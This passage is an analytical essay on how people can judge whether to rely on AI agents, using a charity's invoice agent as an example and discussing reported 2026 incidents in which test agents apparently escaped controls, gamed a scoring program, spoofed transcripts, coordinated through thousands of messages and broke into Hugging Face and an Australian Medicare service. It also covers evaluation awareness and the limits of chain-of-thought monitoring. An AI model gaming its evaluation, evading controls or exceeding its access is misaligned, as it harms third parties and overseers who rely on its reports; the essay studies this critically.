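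Durán thinks transparency doesn't help here, because pointing to the features that produced an output can't justify the output. This seems too quick, since inspection could reveal that the network ignores everything scientifically relevant, a reply he mentions in a footnote. Inspection showed that a well-known program for distinguishing huskies from wolves was using the snow in the background. Someone who only counted its correct answers on snowy photos of wolves would have missed this. An invoice agent that approved anything with a familiar logo could also look accurate until a thief copied the logo.

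### Objections to each side

Transparency has its own problems. An explanation of a complicated model usually comes from a second, simpler program. Durán and Pozzi ask how we know that the second program describes the first one correctly. We could use a third program to explain the second, and so on, or take one of the explanations on faith. They add that an explanation may not lead to understanding. A program might report that it classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, but we still wouldn't know whether the classification was right.

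*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds another objection. Two models could both predict a natural phenomenon perfectly, and each could come with a correct explanation of how it works, though only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist who uses that model will form a true belief about nature, and one who uses the other will form a false belief. Their evidence is equally good, so the first scientist is right by luck. This is a serious problem for people who want to learn about nature from a model, but it matters less to the treasurer, who wants to learn about the agent itself.

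Reliabilism also has a regress, because Durán and Formanek require the sources of evidence to be reliable themselves and say they can't tell us where this chain ends. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions how justification passes from the indicators to a particular output, and whether we can judge an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. Durán and Pozzi also worry about a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators we have count for too much.

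We can also measure reliability in more than one way. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that whether a doctor or a diagnostic system ranks as more reliable can depend on the level at which we compare them. Similarly, an agent might be more reliable than a bookkeeper on invoices in general but less reliable on forged ones. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, how much people and an AI system complement each other as a team. This would count in the agent's favour if the treasurer tended to catch the mistakes the agent missed.

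*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a reliable model can fail to give us knowledge. Knowledge seems to require *safety*, meaning that we couldn't easily have been wrong. Suppose the agent reads an account number correctly but would have misread it if the scan had been slightly crooked. The treasurer has a true belief from a generally reliable system, but she was lucky that it was true.

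The treasurer can't apply most of these measures, whichever is best. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that we can't reasonably expect ordinary people to evaluate a model's reliability, because this takes statistical and computational expertise. It assigns the job to developers and to the authorities that use the model. Under reliabilism, then, the treasurer doesn't have to understand the agent but still has to trust somebody's report about it.

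### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argues that reliability can't depend only on how often an algorithm is right. An error may be so serious that we should stop calling the algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the algorithm's average accuracy. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because its guidance software, which had worked on Ariane 4, tried to store a number too large for the space available.

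Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that we should first find out whether such an error was random. If we run the algorithm again under similar conditions and get the same error, it probably wasn't. We should then look for a fault in our indicators, which he thinks can go wrong in three ways:

- An indicator may be *inadequate*, because it holds only in some conditions. Tests of face recognition from before the pandemic told us little about people in masks.
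- It may be *incorrect*, like the criminal-face network's accuracy score.
- It may be *missing*. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked whether it could tell her drugs from theirs.

This is a good way to investigate an accident but less useful for preventing one. The missing indicator was easy to see after the woman's case, but the treasurer has to decide whether to rely on an agent before she knows which checks are missing. A second run also can't recover a lost rocket or a stolen payment.

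In practice, people can draw on both transparency and reliabilism. They can use an explanation to find a fault that accuracy scores don't show, and run a test to find out whether an attractive explanation is wrong. The more pressing question is how good each kind of evidence is for the agents that companies now sell.

### Behavioural tests

The simplest way to find out how an agent behaves is to give it tasks and watch. A long-standing problem is that machine-learning models do very well in development and then fail in use, because circumstances change or the model was relying on a misleading clue. Recent agents also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they sometimes cheat.

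A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Researchers usually detect it by reading what the model writes before it acts, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

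How much this undermines testing depends on whether the same agent recognises every test. Suppose an untrustworthy agent passes 99% of the tests it recognises and half of the others. If it has a one in five chance of recognising each test, independently of the rest, it will pass ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so repeated testing still works well. But if one in five untrustworthy agents recognises all the tests, the treasurer's confidence has the same upper limit as it had with the bookkeeper. This could easily happen if all the tests share a feature that real work lacks, such as suppliers with obviously invented names.

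When a model cheats on a test, it is unclear how to score it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. METR said the figures were not robust.

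An agent's success rate depends on how we score cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 70 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 10. Its success rate is 70% if we count cheating as failure, 90% if we count it as success, and 87.5% if we leave those attempts out. Someone worried about what an agent could do if it misbehaved might want the highest figure. The treasurer should probably use the lowest, since she gains nothing from an agent that marks a bill as paid without paying it. She should also want to know about the 20 attempts where it cheated, since she may learn more about the agent from them than from any of the three percentages.

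### What an agent writes while it works

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read it as it appears and stop the agent if something looks wrong. This seems to offer some of the transparency that neural networks otherwise lack.

But an agent's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its action. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models gave plausible explanations for answers they had effectively already settled on. People do this too, and the treasurer can't safely assume that a bookkeeper's stated reason for choosing a supplier is always the real one.

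Written reasoning is therefore better at showing that an agent is untrustworthy than at showing that it is trustworthy. Suppose an untrustworthy agent reveals its plan in writing 60% of the time, and a trustworthy agent never writes such a plan. Finding one plan would prove the agent untrustworthy, but finding none would multiply the odds that it is trustworthy by only 1/0.4, or 2.5. If untrustworthy agents revealed their plans only 30% of the time, finding none would multiply the odds by 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

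Evidence from a model's reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's plans for preventing another serious incident. The plan is still reasonable, because the effort of reading the reasoning is small compared with the harm of missing a warning. But a company that relies more on monitoring should also measure how often it catches deliberately planted misbehaviour.

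### Looking inside the model

Some ways of inspecting a model need only its inputs and outputs. Durán and Pozzi describe one that measures how much each input influences a decision. In their example, a program classified "Mr X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, as having a low income. This was surprising because he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The analysis showed that his marital status, family relationships and education had mattered more than his country of origin, although one might have suspected the program of prejudice against Vietnamese people.

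The treasurer could do a rough version of this herself by giving the agent the same invoice several times, changing only the logo, the amount or the bank details, and seeing which changes affect its decision. She needs no expertise to do this, and she could discover something as important as the agent ignoring new bank details.

Researchers with access to the model itself can also study its *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it works. They might look for a pattern that appears when the model's output is false, and then check for it during ordinary work. This method doesn't rely on what the model writes, so it might reveal that a model had recognised a test even if its output didn't mention it.

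It is hard to know what a pattern means. To find one that goes with false statements, researchers need examples they already know are false. It is easy to tell that "Paris is in Spain" is false, but much harder to identify an intention to deceive, because there may be no independent way to tell which examples involve one. A pattern found in simple examples may also mean something different in a long, complicated task. This is a practical form of the regress that Durán and Pozzi describe. Marchal and colleagues say that detecting strategic deceit is still something of an open challenge, and that it remains largely unclear how models weigh conflicting sources.

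### What an agent says about itself

The treasurer could also ask the agent how sure it is. Marchal and colleagues report that models are often poor at estimating what they know and tend to be overconfident, but she can check this. If the agent says it is 95% sure about each of 200 invoices, she should expect about 10 mistakes. If she finds 30, she can treat its "95%" as about 85%. Inaccurate statements of confidence can still be useful if they are off in a consistent way.

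An agent's statements about its own character are much less useful. If an agent says it would never pay a suspicious invoice, we can check that only against what it later does. Hao and Ho's experiments showed how easily training changes what a model says it is. A company could presumably train an agent to describe itself as careful without making it any more careful, whereas a human applicant who exaggerates has come up with the claims herself.

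### Records of use

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. The agent is doing its actual job, so there is no test for it to recognise, and thousands of customers may produce more cases than a laboratory could. A company that recorded every payment its customers disputed would learn a lot about how often its agent paid the wrong account.

However, such records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. They may also describe an older version of the agent, which makes them a poor guide if an update has changed what the charity is relying on. A record helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. If the agent can write to its own records, they are partly its own account of what it did. The treasurer should compare the agent's list of payments with the bank's, as she would for a bookkeeper.

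### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past these controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

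These agents behaved badly, apparently because something was scoring them. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than elsewhere. A model that knows about a test may indeed look safer than it is, but it may also put its score ahead of everything else.

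Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, not counting any spoofed transcripts they failed to recognise.

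In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI said that they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". By late August, the investigators had concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Both accounts suggest that the agents were trying to get a high score, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because moving the answers somewhere safer would do little to stop an agent that was studying the scorer.

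Fortune's July claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" now looks doubtful, at least as a claim about all of the agents. A passage quoted in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. If one agent could see this, it is hard to believe that none of the others could. In a post reprinted by The Code/X Archive, an investigator says that the team got "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of some important questions, including whether the agents knew that their actions were unwanted. The team drew this understanding from the agents' written reasoning, so its accuracy depends on how honest that reasoning was. The team also used AI systems in the investigation. The investigator says they had no strong reason to think these systems would sabotage it, but expects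 such work to get harder.

It is much less clear why the models had become disposed to act this way. CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings says the behaviour first emerged in May, more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's version of the report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but that still leaves out May. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of how the behaviour began.

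According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a proper investigation of causes would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so three people could hardly have completed one in six days.

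Without such an investigation, several explanations remain possible. A commenter on a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that a system trying very hard to complete its task may find that it helps to hide information or influence the evaluator. On this view, the agents need not have wanted anything except success. Or training may have repeatedly rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, so that the models learned to cheat in general. If the pressure of a difficult test was the cause, the same model might do well at easy everyday work, but if the model had learned to cheat in general, we should expect to find smaller cases of cheating there too.

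OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the agents' conduct as unsafe. Running those safeguards on the recorded conduct would test this claim. Detection would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show how the agents would have behaved with the safeguards in place from the start.

The incident is only weak evidence about an invoice agent used by a charity, which has a different job and normally keeps its safeguards. But if the company judges its agent by how many invoices it clears, the incident gives the charity's treasurer a reason to find out who decides that an invoice has been cleared.

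### Which criteria can anyone check?

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose criteria for trusting AI agents as sources of knowledge. The criteria apply to agents that pursue questions without constant human direction and affect what people believe, such as an AI scientist or journalist. Such an agent should be competent, make falsifiable claims, and behave as an intellectually virtuous person would.

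*Competence* is the easiest to check. Many tests already cover factual knowledge, reasoning and citations, but most use a fixed set of questions. Marchal and colleagues also want agents to stay accurate as the world changes. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should reconsider what it believes about the Catholic Church's positions. They also want agents to judge whether other agents are reliable, which current tests mostly don't measure.

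*Falsifiability* combines two demands that are better kept apart. The first is that an agent should say what would prove its conclusion wrong, which is easy to check. If the agent says that an account belongs to the landlord and that a call to his usual number would settle it, the treasurer can make the call. The second is that the agent should faithfully describe how it reached its conclusion, which nobody can yet check with much confidence. The treasurer can test the claim about the account even if that description is false.

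*Virtuous behaviour* includes truthfulness, humility about what one knows, and a readiness to look for evidence against one's own view. Marchal and colleagues set aside whether an AI system can really have virtues. They say that an agent which reliably behaves this way does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever is going on inside it. A reliabilist would accept this. But the agent must also behave this way when it thinks nobody is checking, and tests have the most trouble reproducing those situations. Marchal and colleagues also say that current agents don't seek the truth for its own sake. An agent may check that a citation exists, for instance, because its training rewarded this.

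| Criterion | What people can check now | What is still hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge, reasoning and citations on set questions | Accuracy as facts change; judgement of other agents |
| Falsifiability | Whether a claim comes with a test, and whether it passes | Whether the stated reasoning produced the claim |
| Truthfulness and humility | False statements on known facts; whether confidence matches accuracy | Deliberate deception, especially by an agent that recognises tests |
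| Seeking the truth | Whether the agent looks for contrary evidence during a test | Whether it would do so when nothing rewarded it |

The treasurer can do some of these checks with a phone and a few sample invoices. The harder ones require access to the model, its training or its full records. For most commercial agents, only the companies that build and run them have that access.

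## What outsiders can know about organisations

The treasurer could ask those companies what their own checks found, but an organisation has more control over what it tells her than a person does. A bookkeeper with something to hide has to face the treasurer every week, and may contradict herself. A company can have lawyers and a press office go over each sentence before anyone outside reads it. It can publish only the tests that went well. Its staff know the most about it, but their contracts may forbid them to talk.

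A company has to write down much of what it is trying to do so that its staff can do it. It keeps minutes and files accounts, and many people know some part of what happened. So good evidence about a company often exists, but outsiders have difficulty getting hold of it.

### Publishing information and letting people assess it

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC radio lectures, O'Neill doubted that it would help outsiders much if companies published more. She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may write less honestly. An employer who fears a complaint, for example, may write a bland reference. More information can also confuse readers more. In her view, outsiders need to be able to assess what they hear, which means tracing a claim to whoever made it, asking questions and checking some of it for themselves.

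Suppose a company reports, in a 200-page document, that its invoice agent handled 99.2% of test invoices correctly. The treasurer still can't tell who chose the invoices, how many looked like real forgeries, or whether this was the company's first attempt at the test or its tenth. If the company instead published 500 of the invoices with the agent's decision on each, she would have less to read and could judge the agent better.

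Alfano and Huijts want institutions to explain how they reached their decisions, because this reveals which reasons they take seriously. They also list ways of informing people that make distrust reasonable, all of which are possible even when a company publishes hundreds of pages. Several come from a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide underground. Residents at first had no information that covered local costs and benefits and was endorsed by several parties. Officials labelled their fears emotional, and critics claimed that a professor's unfavourable report had been kept out of the decision.

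O'Neill later suggested that trustworthy people should make themselves vulnerable to those who rely on them, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything the customer doesn't like. The company selling the invoice agent could promise to refund any payment sent to the wrong account. If it handles 10,000 payments a month, averaging £300, an agent that misdirects one in 1,000 will cost it £3,000 a month, and one that misdirects one in 100,000 will cost it £30. The company with the worse agent therefore has more reason not to make the promise, and the treasurer can work this out without understanding either agent. She does need to know that the company could pay, because a firm that expects to close soon can promise refunds it won't have to pay.

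### Promises and ownership

A kept promise is good evidence of a company's trustworthiness if keeping it was expensive and outsiders can tell that it was kept. Outsiders also learn more from a broken promise if they can check it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this work had never received anything like that much. Outsiders can't see how a company divides up its computing power, so they couldn't have discovered this from OpenAI's publications. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one.

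Ownership is easier to look up than conduct, and from it the treasurer can learn who gains if the company cuts corners. Ownership is a less reliable guide to who would win an argument inside the company. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had his position back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Someone who had studied only the company's legal documents would have expected the board to win.

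The documents still have some value, since a board with no power to dismiss anyone could not even have tried to. But rules that nobody has yet needed to enforce are weak evidence, like the clean record of a bookkeeper nobody has offered a bribe. Outsiders learn most when the rules require one thing and financial interests favour another.

### What OpenAI told Australia

Companies also reveal a good deal when something goes wrong, because they then have to decide whether to disclose embarrassing facts. OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026. While reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face incident, it found that one of its agents had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

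The agent was an experimental model without all the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that the agent was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. Instead it got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

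The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. They are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the break-in on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare service |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
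| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by now, nine days after the email |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The 54 days between the break-in and 12 August are mainly evidence about competence, because OpenAI was running an agent that could break into a government website and didn't notice the break-in. By then OpenAI knew, so the next 29 days are evidence about willingness. It didn't tell the agency for at least four weeks, and then it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

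At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). This suggests that the company had been waiting until it knew more, which is believable and a mistake many careful people would make. But a company that had spent the four weeks hoping to avoid a scandal could say the same thing, so the statement is weak evidence of why OpenAI waited.

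The first account was also wrong on an important point. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (such as passwords and access keys). In its statement of 28 September, it said the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned more in between, and correcting a mistake in public counts in its favour. But for more than two weeks, anyone at the agency who believed the email would have seen less need to change the passwords than there was.

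The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it went looking for such incidents and reported this one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. A company determined to hide its failures would have had a fair chance of hiding this one. The Hugging Face incident weakens this evidence somewhat, because it had already drawn attention to OpenAI's agents and made it more dangerous to stay silent and get caught.

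Others can also assess the later account, because it describes what the models did on each of four Australian websites, and each agency can compare that with its own server logs. In the account, OpenAI admits, for example, that agents found an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency, and that it isn't sure how much of what the agents retrieved was meant to be public.

The apologies are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the access was unauthorised and that the company "should have handled our response better". By then the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had made the matter public, and almost any company would have apologised, whatever it intended to do next. Kwon's promises may prove more informative. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The next organisation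 to find an OpenAI agent in its logs can check whether OpenAI had already notified it.

Australians had little choice about this. Clark distinguishes relying on something as a state of mind from "bare reliance", which exists whenever your plans would fail without the thing, whatever you think or know. A patient in Melbourne may never have used ChatGPT, but her health system depended on OpenAI keeping its experiments under control. Unlike the treasurer, she could not have protected herself by choosing another company. Evidence about a company therefore matters to people who will never be its customers.

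Counting the incidents that companies admit is a poor way to judge them. If one company has 10 incidents and reports nine, while another has 50 and reports five, the second will look safer. To compare the two, a customer would need some idea of how many incidents each had failed to report, and only someone who can look for incidents independently could tell her. A customer who punishes every admission also gives companies a reason to admit less.

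The tabled documents are useful for the opposite reason to the apologies, because they weren't written for the public. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them, and they show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. But a government can table only what it holds, so the public has learned much more about the government's nine days than about OpenAI's 29.

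On 10 November, the government said it would set up an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't report cyber incidents rapidly or don't allow independent checks of their models. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review recommends only that officials *consider* reporting requirements and sets no rule or start date, and the government doesn't plan to introduce its legislation until 2027. The Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* therefore seems premature in presenting prompt reporting as something companies already have to do. For now, as Computertrends itself says, companies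 decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law.

Governments can also ask people to take their word for things. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review made clear that the country had very good cybersecurity protections, and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence about that". The government hasn't released the review, apparently for national security reasons. Those reasons may be sound, but O'Neill would say that the government has given Australians an assurance they have no way to assess.

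### Staff who speak out

Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they see what the organisation doesn't publish. Their evidence is particularly good when they give something up to provide it. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. People who merely dislike a former employer don't usually give up that much money to be free to criticise it. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take back anyone's shares.

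Such a sacrifice is evidence that an employee is sincere, but she can still be wrong. She may have misunderstood what a team other than her own was doing. Those who leave are also unlikely to be typical, since worried employees have more reason to leave. Outsiders should give more weight to a specific claim that others could confirm, such as the claim about computing power, than to a general warning.

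The agreements also affect what outsiders can infer when nobody complains. Suppose that somebody would speak out at half of the companies hiding a serious danger, and would mistakenly do so at one in 50 of the others. Silence then multiplies the odds that a company is not hiding a serious danger by 0.98/0.5, or nearly 2. Now suppose that threats to people's shares mean somebody would speak out at only one in 20 of the companies hiding a danger. Silence then multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so it is almost no evidence that a company is safe. A company that silences its staff therefore gains little trust from their silence if outsiders know about the agreements, but OpenAI's were themselves confidential.

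Some laws now protect employees who raise concerns. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act gives employees confidential channels for reporting safety concerns and protects those who use them. This should make it more likely that somebody with the power to act will hear about a danger. It may do less for the public, because managers can deal with a confidential report without telling anyone outside.

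### Ratings by outsiders

Few customers have time to read safety policies and follow parliamentary hearings, so they might prefer to look up a grade. The best-known grades for AI companies are in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Independent experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

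Experts the companies don't employ give the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence behind them, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can see why the experts gave it. But most of the evidence is what companies chose to publish or write in a questionnaire. A company that drafts excellent policies and ignores them could get a better grade than one that takes more care but writes less down. The institute's opinions about how companies should behave also affect what it measures.

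An overall grade can hide a poor grade in the area a reader cares about. Two companies averaged a C+, but no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The index is mostly about catastrophes, and none of its six areas covers the charity treasurer's concern, which is paying the right landlord. She could still learn from it whether a company answers questions from outsiders.

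Outsiders get better evidence if they test the products without warning. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes one such check, which a US senator had requested. Government investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The companies couldn't choose the tests or prepare for them. But the investigators ran too few trials to compare the chatbots and didn't name them in the detailed findings, so customers can't use the results to choose between them.

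### Who chooses the auditor

None of these outsiders can demand to see a company's internal records. An auditor can, but someone else then has to decide whether to believe the auditor, so the regress of checkers returns. This is less worrying if the auditor has no reason to please the company, which depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor, and on what the auditor is allowed to see.

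The history of financial auditing gives some reason to doubt auditors' independence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that concealed enormous debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. Andersen had a reputation to protect, but it may have been more immediately worried about losing Enron as a client.

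Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. In O'Neill's terms, SB 315 adds someone who can assess what developers disclose.

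However, the auditor works for the company it audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor who is too strict one year may risk losing the next year's contract. The Dutch residents complained similarly about officials who seemed to pick their own experts.

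The Act limits what a company can keep from the auditor and the public. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Companies that break the law face civil penalties. But the public can't sue them under the Act, and some of the information is exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders will still depend on the state to enforce the Act.

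Under the Act, developers write their own plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so an auditor checking compliance could confirm that a company had followed its plan in every detail without giving anyone a reason to think the plan was good. That would still be worth knowing, because a company that ignores its plan is worse. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the duties on plans and audits follow a separate timetable, so it is too early to say how strict the auditors will be.

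As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed people to report an auditor's misconduct to it. Companies could still choose their auditors, but an auditor that approved everything would risk a record of complaints that other clients and the public could hold against it. The two approaches could work well together, because a company's freedom to choose matters less if every auditor on the list has something to lose by being lenient.

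The White House Accord of 2026 is voluntary, so a company that falls out with its auditor can legally switch to a more agreeable one or abandon the accord. The company's promise is still some evidence that it will comply, because breaking it in public would be embarrassing, but the embarrassment may be small if several companies break their promises together.

Some AI companies also pledged in 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator who is there every day can notice things nobody would put in a file for a visiting auditor, such as a test that staff quietly stopped running. But she may also come to like her colleagues and see problems their way. And if her access rests only on a pledge, the company can decide which meetings she attends and when she has to leave. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced a similar problem when OpenAI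 asked them to look only at one week in July.

Under the Australian plan, the government's AI Safety Institute would assess companies' models, and the regulator could penalise a company that refused. Because companies wouldn't choose their assessor, the institute wouldn't have to fear losing a client. It may still face some pressure to be lenient, since the same government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also asked how anyone would know whether the people testing the models were capable of it.

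Government oversight reassures people only if they already trust the government. Alfano and Huijts report a survey about a possible carbon storage project, in which people's trust in the government affected their overall trust in those running the project much more than their trust in the companies did. They infer that a trusted government can make up for a distrusted industry, at least in some cases. They recommend only as much trust as the institutions deserve, and an overseer that missed problems would leave people trusting the companies more than they should.

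These schemes are also aimed at the developers of the largest models, and the company selling the invoice agent may just rent a model from one of them. An auditor may then have examined the developer's plans for preventing a biological attack, while nobody independent has examined how the seller stores the charity's bank details. If the seller does offer the treasurer an auditor's report, she should ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor wasn't allowed to see, and whether any earlier auditor reached a different conclusion.

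## What should guide reliance

Even with a reassuring report from an auditor, the treasurer won't be certain that the agent is trustworthy. She has to decide whether she is sure enough to rely on the agent, and that depends on how much the charity stands to gain or lose.

### How sure is sure enough?

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compares deciding to trust someone with deciding whether to place a bet. The truster puts something in another person's hands, and ends up better off if that person comes through and worse off if not. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee performs well, *G* the gain if so, and *L* the loss if not. Relying is worthwhile on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

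*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner phones Hambros, a London bank, because he needs £200,000 within half an hour to get his ship released from an Amsterdam shipyard. The manager arranges the payment at once, with nothing signed. The bank hopes to gain future business in return. If that business is worth £2,000, the manager must be more than 99% sure of repayment (200,000/202,000) for the bank to expect a gain.

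Suppose the invoice agent would save the charity £5,000 a year in the treasurer's time, but a forged invoice could cost it £45,000. The treasurer then needs to be more than 90% confident in the agent to rely on it (45,000/50,000). If the charity caps what the agent can pay out, so that it could lose only £5,000, the threshold falls to 50%. If the charity receives a legacy and could lose £195,000, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

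Repeated checks may never make her that confident. With the figures we used for the bookkeeper, they raise her confidence from 80% to at most about 95.2%, because some untrustworthy agents recognise the checks. The last column shows the average result for a treasurer at this ceiling.

| Possible loss | Confidence needed | Average result at 95.2% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 50% | Gain of about £4,500 |
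| £45,000 | 90% | Gain of about £2,600 |
| £195,000 | 97.5% | Loss of about £4,500 |

With the cap, she is confident enough before she runs any checks. With £45,000 at risk, two clean checks are enough, because they raise her confidence from 80% to about 91%. With £195,000 at risk, no number of the same checks is enough. Adding one check that no agent can recognise would raise her confidence to just over 97.5%, but the average gain would be only about £74. She would do better to keep the legacy in another account.

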